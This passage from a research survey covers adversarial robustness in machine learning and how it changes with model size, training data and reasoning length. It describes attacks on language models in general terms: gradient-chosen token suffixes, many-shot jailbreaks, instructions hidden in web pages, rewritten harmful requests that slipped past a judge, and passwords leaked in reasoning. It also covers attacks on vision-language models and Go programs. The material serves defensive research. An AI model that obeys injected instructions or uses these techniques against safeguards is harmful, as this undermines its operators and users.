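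Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by comparing models that differ mainly in size. The Pythia models, which share a design and a training set, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and the Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers turned both sets into classifiers for tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam, so that a program could check whether an attack had worked. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the text.

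On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was judging whether one word was longer than another. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were steadily more robust in only one test, which used chat versions and harmful requests. The chat versions had received safety training, which the classifiers lacked, and Howe's group think larger models learn more from it.

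A comparison of reward models also found no steady gain in robustness from size. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores in training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three strong reward models from the same series. In three of the attacks, a program edited a bad answer until it scored higher than a good one. In the fourth, the program inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, and the attack succeeded if the score rose. The table gives attack success rates.

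| Parameters | Typing errors and repeated words | Token swaps chosen by gradient | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle model was the hardest to fool by editing, and the largest was the easiest to fool with an unrelated sentence. One model of each size and 100 prompts are too few to establish a trend, but the table does show that the largest model in a series isn't always more robust than the smallest.

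Size can even help the attacker. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work by Anil and others, who filled a prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to copy. This often worked better on larger models, which are better at learning from a prompt. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Ren and others that models trained with more computation tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks. However, those models differed in many ways besides size, including their safety training. Comparisons of successive commercial models have the same problem, because their developers change many things at once.

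### Data and parameters in theory

There are theoretical reasons to expect robust models to need more data and more parameters than ordinary ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite averages. They proved that a single training example can be enough for high clean accuracy when the noise is below a certain level, but that high robust accuracy under an l-infinity bound can require a number of examples that grows roughly as the square root of the number of input values. No learning method can succeed with fewer, because the examples wouldn't contain enough information about the averages.

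In an invented case, each input has 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image. Each value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the learner has to estimate which class has which average from training examples. The noise on each value has a standard deviation of 4.5. The learner flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may then change each value by 0.5.

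| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. The noise hardly affects how the model classifies ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it. Averaging more examples reduces the noise.

The result depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt's group also analysed inputs whose values are all exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can undo small changes to these inputs by rounding each value, so robustness requires no extra data. Photographs don't resemble either dataset, and the theorem doesn't give the number of photographs a robust classifier would need.

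Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered the number of parameters. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of $d$ values each, including some of the random noise in their labels. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its steepness, meaning the most its output can change per unit of l-2 change in the input, must be at least

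$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting $n$ training examples takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is roughly 150 million parameters. The proof assumes that the inputs have the concentration property described earlier for spheres, and that the weights aren't extremely large.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth model, and many networks that have them are still brittle after ordinary training. The theorem is also about memorising noisy examples, so we can infer much less from it about networks like the most robust CIFAR-10 one, which was trained on each of several hundred million images only once or twice and never fitted them exactly.

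Experiments support the idea that robust training needs larger networks. Mądry's group found in 2017 that a network large enough to classify ordinary digits well could fail to learn anything useful when they trained it on adversarial examples of digits.

### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much size and data help when a network trains on attacked images. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. The group adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They made the images with several generators of different quality. With their fitted constants, the law is

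$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $F$ is a standard measure of how much the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones, and is zero for a perfect generator. The loss $L$ combines errors on clean and attacked images. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither affects the last. The group fitted a straight line, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, to convert the loss into robust accuracy.

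The law also showed that earlier networks were too large for their training sets, and that adding parameters helped only if the training set grew too. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255. The previous record holder of the same type had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% with the same amount of training computation.

The group trained its best network, which had 366 million parameters, on 500 million images drawn from the original training set and 300 million different synthetic images. Training took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, and the formula, with $F = 1.65$ for the best generator, predicts 73.6%. The agreement is slightly less exact than it looks, because the formula predicts accuracy under a weaker attack, which is usually about a point higher. Even so, the prediction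 was close for a network larger than any used to fit the formula.

Training takes about $7822\,ND$ operations. The table below gives the accuracy the law predicts, using the rounded constants, if the developer splits the computation optimally between model size and data.

| Operations | With the best generator of 2024 | With a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73% | 78% |
| $10^{24}$ | 79% | 84% |
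| $10^{27}$ | 82% | 87% |
| $10^{30}$ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Each thousandfold increase in computation closes a little over half of the remaining gap to the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate assumes a perfect generator of synthetic training images, and with the generators they had, no amount of computation would be enough.

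The plateau near 90% is an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude, and it depends on the form of the equation. The group also fitted a simpler law with no constant term, under which loss keeps falling toward zero. For one good generator at $10^{25}$ operations, this law predicts a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two laws with a constant term. The same conversion gives accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. All three laws predict slow progress at affordable budgets, but the runs so far aren't enough to determine where it stops.

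Later results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the law but hardly test it. The 2024 network still had the highest reliable score in 2026, and a real test would have to use far more computation on the same method. Scaling has also helped on ImageNet. According to Zaremba and colleagues, Wang and others (2024) adversarially trained a network of about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples. It reached 71% robust accuracy at 4/255, more than 10 points above earlier work. The bound is half the one used for CIFAR-10 and the images are much larger, so the constants for CIFAR-10 don't apply.

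### Images that people get wrong too

A limit below 100% could mean that the training method is inadequate or that the test is impossible to pass. Bartoldson's group examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence. The three people later labelled the clean versions.

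On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they had also been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. The group conclude that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

They also counted such images directly, and the count was lower. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had made a horse look like a dog, for example, rather than just blurring it.

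The attack caused only some of the human error. The participants did about 25% better on the clean versions but still got some wrong, because the pictures are tiny and many of the ones the network got wrong are difficult. Three colleagues who knew the dataset are also a very small sample. The group describe the test as small and put part of it online for others to try.

These findings weaken the assumption that an image within 8/255 of a labelled photograph keeps its label. The assumption fails here partly because the network is robust, so an attack often has to change what the picture shows to fool it. Attacks on an even more robust network might produce a larger share of invalid images, so the one-tenth share found here isn't a fixed property of the bound.

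Robust classification on CIFAR-10 is still unsolved, but a perfect score is the wrong target. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, leaving a gap of 17 points, about the same as on the full test set. The human estimate is generous, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes most likely to fool people. The human estimate on the full test set and the law's plateau are both close to 90%, but this may be a coincidence, since the first comes from three people's labels and the second from an uncertain extrapolation.

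### Larger language models and stronger attackers

Size helps language models more when they train on attacks. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

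Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more. They were also more robust to slight changes in the attack. The classifiers had trained on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text. When Howe's group moved the tokens to a point 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones kept less. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

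Attackers also gain from more computation. Their success rate rose smoothly as they ran the search for longer, both before and after adversarial training. Howe's group then measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the results form a line with a slope below 1 for every model they studied, which means that doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubles the computation the attacker needs.

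Suppose the slope is 0.6, an invented figure. If the developer doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needs only $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5, times as much computation as before to succeed equally often, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. But the lines for larger models are higher, which means an attacker needs more computation against a larger model given the same amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computation than defending it.

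That forecast is the most speculative part of the paper. Part of the advantage exists because the attacker has to run the model at every step, and large models take more computation to run. In Qwen2.5 models without adversarial training, attacks on large and small models took similar numbers of steps. A defence that relies on this extra computation weakens as computation gets cheaper, and it does nothing against someone who already knows a prompt that works. The tests also used classifiers and short added strings, rather than people trying to jailbreak a chatbot.

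An evaluator who underestimates how much computation an attacker will use can badly misjudge a defence. Tamber and colleagues attacked a model that finds passages relevant to a search query, using character and word edits to push an irrelevant passage to the top of the results. Training the model against such edits appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 72.16% to 9.28%. When the attack could test sixteen times as many candidate edits, it succeeded 99.66% of the time without the training and 78.01% with it. The training did make attacks harder, but much of its apparent benefit came from stopping the attack early.

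### More computation before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can make it reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Longer reasoning usually reduced the attacker's success rate, in many cases nearly to zero. The same happened when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model was reading. Sometimes the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

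Longer reasoning also helped against a collection of known jailbreaks, but not against a program that kept rewriting harmful requests. That program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of computation. Its rewrites often removed any sign of bad intent, so answering them may not have broken OpenAI's rules, but the automatic judge still counted the answers as harmful. Zaremba's group therefore blame a mismatch between the judge and the rules, which a model can't resolve by reasoning longer about how to apply the rules.

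Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
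| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed 23 attempts at the highest level and 11 at the lowest, with little difference among the middle three. They still found all 20 prompts at every level, and the extra attempts are not much of an obstacle for a determined attacker.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on 12 open models and found a similar pattern. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that one model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

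Their main criticism is that the benefit assumes the attacker sees only the final answer. A model told to protect a password may write the password in its reasoning while deciding not to reveal it. If each token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of containing something harmful, the chance that $L$ tokens contain at least one such slip is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand (an invented figure), that chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, they found that every type of attack succeeded more often when the reasoning was longer. One model's reasoning was free of the injected instruction about 90% of the time at the lowest limit on reasoning length, but less than 20% at the highest.

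A mistake in a model's reasoning isn't always a security failure. A leaked password does harm wherever it appears, but an injected instruction that the model reasons about but doesn't follow may do none. Hiding the reasoning helps only partly, because some models can use tools while they reason and may act on a bad instruction before they answer.

Reasoning helped much less against altered images. Zaremba's group tested a version of o1 on photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that increasing the reasoning to the highest level shown lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. They argue that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input well enough to apply its instructions.

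To test this, they gave three open vision-language models an explicit instruction to ignore text in an image, then used PGD on the image to make each model repeat that text. The models differed in how much adversarial training their developers had given them. The instruction made the attack clearly harder on the model with the most adversarial training and made almost no difference on the middle one. The attack on the model with no adversarial training succeeded only when the instruction was present. They did only two runs per setting, but the ordering fits their explanation.

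They also adversarially trained the image encoder of a larger reasoning model and tested it on the photographs altered to fool Bard. After this training, longer reasoning raised accuracy much more than it had before. On a picture of a weevil, the original model reasoned that the insect had no snout and answered wrongly, while the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times. But the photographs had not been designed to fool the retrained encoder, so an adaptive attack might remove some of the gain.

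When PGD did succeed against the most robust of the three open models, the attacker had to change what the picture showed, as with the invalid CIFAR-10 images. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to call a football a cube, and the attack made the ball look like a cube.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether highly capable systems are also robust, because its best programs are far stronger than any person and the winner of each game is clear. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, while keeping KataGo's weights fixed. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at settings that make it stronger than any human.

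The attacking program was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by leading it into positions that rarely arise in normal games, especially ones in which a group of stones forms a ring. KataGo misjudged whether the ring was safe and lost it. The method also worked against other leading Go programs, and people could learn it and win without a computer's help. KataGo considers possible continuations before each move, much as a reasoning model works through steps before it answers. Letting it search longer reduced the attacker's win rate but did not remove the weakness.

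The program's developers then trained it on such positions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variants of it. Go has no pixels to adjust and no limit on how unusual a position may be. The defenders couldn't stop the attacks even though they knew what kind to expect and Go has an exact definition of success, which jailbreaks lack.
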